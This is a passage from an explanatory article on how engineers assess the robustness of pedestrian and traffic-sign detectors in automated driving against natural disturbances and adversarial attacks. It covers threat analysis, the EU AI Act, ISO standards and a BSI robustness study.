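The maker could also exclude heavy noise from the operational design domain. The shuttle would then miss about 0.2% of pedestrians in the remaining encounters, but the claim would hold only if the shuttle could recognize heavy noise and stop. The second result of an information-loss test, whether the system reports a lost view, is therefore directly relevant to this calculation.

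A missed detection does not always lead to a crash. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare miss directly in front of the car can outweigh many harmless ones. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to cover that distance, but common metrics count this miss the same as any other.

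The three conditions may also not cover everything. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch consider it practically impossible to list all relevant properties of an open road, and roads also change, as they did when electric scooters arrived. If 0.1% of encounters involved an unlisted condition and the detector missed half of those pedestrians, the total would rise by 0.05 percentage points, or about a sixth. Monitoring the shuttle in service is the main way to find such conditions.

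### Why attacks need a threat analysis

Suppose a researcher's printed pattern hides pedestrians in 100% of trials. This figure is the probability of a miss once someone has put up the pattern, so it belongs in the miss-rate column. The frequency column is still empty because the trials don't measure how often such patterns appear. If one encounter in ten million involved such a pattern, the attack would add 0.00001 percentage points to the total. At one in 1,000, it would add 0.1 points, as much as the wet lens.

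Counting past attacks would only partly fill the gap because attackers, unlike rain, respond to the detector. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain this in terms of who moves first. If attackers had to fix their method before the maker built the network, their images would follow a fixed distribution that the maker could sample and train on. In practice, attackers can study the finished network and adapt to it, so there is no fixed distribution to sample. A year without attacks may only mean that nobody had yet published a pattern that worked.

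Security engineers therefore look at the attacker's means, motive and opportunity. Here are three ways to make cars miss a stop sign:

| Attack | Means | Opportunity | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change pixels inside the car | software access and a copy of the network | one car or fleet that the attacker has broken into | harm a particular target |
| Put a computed sticker on the sign | a printer and a similar network | a few minutes at the roadside | make some cars fail without alerting other drivers |
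| Put a bag over the sign | a bag | a few minutes at the roadside | cause any crash |

The attack's success rate is still useful because it affects how much skill and effort the attacker needs. Many more people could use a sticker that works on most networks from most angles than one that works only on a specific network from a particular angle.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) presents threat analysis alongside hazard analysis, the usual method for accidents. A hazard analysis rates severity, exposure and controllability, meaning whether a driver could still prevent the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. A threat analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility.

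One of their examples is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. They rate its impact as high, because the car may crash, and its feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is high. They rate tampering with the training images as more feasible.

Threat ratings are expert judgements, and two teams could reasonably disagree about them. A rating of "high" cannot meaningfully be added to a miss rate of 0.294%, so a safety case needs a separate argument for attacks.

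### The dispute over adversarial tests as safety evidence

Engineers agree that adversarial tests matter for security. They disagree about whether a failure under attack also reveals something about accidents.

One objection is that natural disturbances such as rain aren't optimized against the network, so they are very unlikely to produce a pattern like one computed from its gradients. The linear detector in the discussion of geometry supports this, since a small chosen change defeated it but larger random noise almost never would.

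The objection that harmful inputs are unlikely to occur by chance is weaker for modifications with only a few settings. If a search finds that a sign becomes unreadable at a certain angle and brightness, ordinary traffic will eventually produce that combination. A million cars that each pass 200 pedestrians a day have 200 million encounters, so a failure with a probability of one in 100 million per encounter would happen about twice a day. A test with a few thousand images would almost certainly miss it. A harmful pattern of dirt also has to form only once if it stays on the lens.

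Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom have to keep their perturbations small. They distinguish five cases, ranging from changes that people must not be able to notice to inputs with no restrictions. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past a copyright filter, but doesn't need to make the changes invisible because viewers will tolerate obvious cropping.

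The same is often true on the road, where a bag over a stop sign hides it from every network. *Automated driving as an AI application area*, a web page by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes attackers who project traffic signs onto walls or show them on electronic billboards. A network that reports a stop sign on the wall has classified the image correctly. The car needs context to determine that the sign doesn't apply, so passing a robustness test gives no assurance against this attack.

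The argument is sound, but it counts against only one kind of test. Willers and colleagues consider patches in the car's surroundings a more practical threat than altered camera data, which is a reason to test patches. Gilmer and colleagues limit their criticism to research motivated by security, so they don't show that small perturbations are useless for studying accidents.

Supporters of adversarial tests argue that they expose networks that rely on features people don't use. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes an audit of a traffic-sign classifier that illustrates this. The auditors made heatmaps for 60 images of each type of sign to check what the classifier relied on. It passed because the heatmaps showed that the centre of the image mattered most, but its accuracy under PGD attack was only about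 21%. Relying on the right part of the image did not make this classifier robust to adversarial perturbations.

A failure under attack doesn't prove that a detector relies on strange features. A linear detector whose weights form a plain template of a pedestrian would still fail under attack. To test whether a detector relies on a suspected feature, such as the texture of a jacket, engineers can vary that feature in ordinary images and see whether the detector misses more people. If it does, they can measure how common such jackets are and include them in the estimate of the overall miss rate.

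Adversarial tests can also find failures that random sampling misses, as Webb and colleagues' directed search did. But a failure that does not appear in ten billion random samples must be extremely rare in the distribution sampled. If that distribution matched real driving conditions, such failures would add very little to the accident rate. They matter if the distribution is partly guesswork, as it usually is, or if an attacker can cause them deliberately.

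An adversarial failure is a useful lead for the accident argument, but engineers have to follow it up with natural images. It is also direct evidence, for the security argument, that someone with the stated access could carry out an attack.

### How law and standards divide the matter

The EU AI Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that may arise in the system or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can provide this resilience. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against people who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and it names adversarial examples. A test with a rain-covered lens is therefore relevant to paragraph 4, while a test with a sticker computed to fool the network is relevant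 to paragraph 5.

Neither paragraph sets a threshold. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to declare a robustness score. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the terms used in machine-learning research.

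The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15 also doesn't bind type-approved cars directly. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, they remain under vehicle law, and the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds AI rules to that law.

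Engineers get more detailed guidance from standards:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | standard, 2022 | hazards from the limits of a system that has no fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | publicly available specification, 2024 | safety of AI in road vehicles |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | standard, 2021 | vehicle cybersecurity, including threat analysis |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | technical report, 2021 | overview of robustness tests for neural networks |
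| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | standard, 2023 | formal methods, such as proofs |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | draft for comment, December 2025 | statistical methods |

Under ISO 21448, analysts trace a hazard back through a chain of causes. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, an adversarial patch is the triggering condition. It activates a weakness in the network, the network misses a stop sign, and the car may fail to stop. The same patch would also appear in a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, so the two analyses overlap. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend doing them together, starting from a shared description of the system. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning.

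The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural networks in general. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), explains what different methods can show. Statistical methods check whether a score reaches a threshold, formal methods check whether a property can be proved, and empirical methods such as field trials show how well the property holds in a realistic setting. None of these methods assesses robustness as a whole.

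The draft third part, by ISO/IEC (2025), would require developers to describe the domain of use, and to choose and justify a threshold before the test. This would prevent them from relaxing the threshold after a bad result. They would also have to test meaningful combinations of perturbations. The draft allows a system to achieve robustness by handing over to a human operator, in which case the test has to check whether the system detects the problem.

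The draft includes adversarial robustness in robustness within the intended domain, so unlike the AI Act, it puts accidental and adversarial changes under one heading. The measure is the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation. The draft lists FGSM and PGD as possible methods but doesn't require PGD, the stronger of the two, so two laboratories could follow it and report very different rates for the same network.

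### The German traffic-sign study

A case study for BSI shows what such a procedure looks like in practice. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested two classifiers on a collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They had trained one from scratch, and it was 97.4% accurate on clean images. The other had first learned from ImageNet and was 99.0% accurate. The procedure had five steps:

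1. List the changes that traffic signs and cameras undergo on the road, such as rotation, poor light, noise and stickers.
2. Set a range for each change, for example rotations of up to 15 degrees.
3. Search that range for a setting that makes the network give a wrong label.
4. Calculate the share of images on which the search found no error, leaving out images that the network had misclassified from the start.
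5. Look for patterns in the failures, improve the training data and repeat the test.

Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, and uniform changes of brightness and hue. The scores were much lower when the change in brightness could vary across the image, as it does on a partly shaded sign, and very low for ordinary stickers of varying size, position and angle. Under $L_\infty$ perturbations, about half of the images were robust for the network trained from scratch. Almost none were robust for the other network, even though it was more accurate on clean images. Direct sunlight and very low brightness were among the conditions that caused failures.

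The tester can't add these scores directly to the sum of misses, because an image counts as failed if even one setting causes an error. Suppose 13.5% of images fail the rotation test, each at just one of the 31 whole-degree angles between −15 and +15. A random angle would then cause an error only 0.4% of the time. To get a miss rate, the tester would have to sample each angle as often as it occurs on the road.

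The study also shows why the conditions can't be treated one by one. The score was 94.7% for shifting the image, 93.0% for scaling it and 85.5% for doing both. At most 5.3% of images failed the first test and at most 7.0% failed the second, so at least 87.7% passed both. Only 85.5% passed the combined test, so at least 2.2% of the images failed only when the two changes were combined. A sum with separate rows for "wet lens" and "night" would leave out such failures, so it also needs a row for a wet lens at night.

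Berghoff and colleagues did only limited testing of targeted attacks and expect that specialized attacks would lower the scores further. They also expect car makers' networks to do better than theirs, which they trained with few resources. The results are therefore weak evidence about cars on sale.

The study didn't set a pass mark. Alagarswamy and colleagues added that step in a follow-up project, also funded by BSI, which produced 50 audit requirements. For each one, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure and gives a verdict. One requirement limits the worst-case error. The auditors chose heavy rain as the worst case and required accuracy above 90%. The classifier reached about 79% on 2,580 images with simulated rain, so it failed. When they replaced the rain with PGD, it reached about 21% and failed again.

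The two failures support different conclusions. An error rate of 21% could be multiplied by the frequency of heavy rain and added to the sum if there were evidence that the simulated rain resembles real rain, and if the images reflected how common each sign is on the road. The 2,580 images may have included 60 of each type, which would give a rare sign the same weight as a speed limit sign.

The 79% error rate under PGD belongs in the threat analysis, but it needs checking before it is used there. The perturbation budget was 0.3. If that is an $L_\infty$ limit on a 0-to-1 scale, it is nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and an undefended network would normally get almost every image wrong. The 21% accuracy suggests that the attack was weak or that the budget used another norm. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks a larger threat and more important to test.

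BSI describes the project as a first step towards a technical guideline. In July 2026, it published a draft framework for auditing AI systems in general, with comments open until 31 August, according to the consultancy usd's *A5* (2026).

### What a pass or a failure supports

The table applies to a test with a stated network, data set and strength setting. Mixed corruptions such as fog need the evidence in both of the first two rows.

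| Family | What a pass supports | What a failure shows | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information loss | The network copes with the tested sizes, positions and fills, or the system reports that it can't see. | This loss, with this fill, causes an error without a warning. | How often and for how long such losses occur; how much of an object must stay visible; tests with real dirt and obstacles |
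| Noise | The miss rate is below a stated limit for noise like that in the test. | Noise of this kind and strength causes errors at the measured rate. | How often such noise occurs in the operational design domain; a match with the camera's real noise; enough samples for rare misses |
| Adversarial perturbations | The attacks tried found no error within the budget. If there is a proof, no such error exists on the tested images. | An attacker with the stated access can cause this error. | A threat analysis; physical tests with a moving vehicle; a check whether similar changes occur without an attacker |
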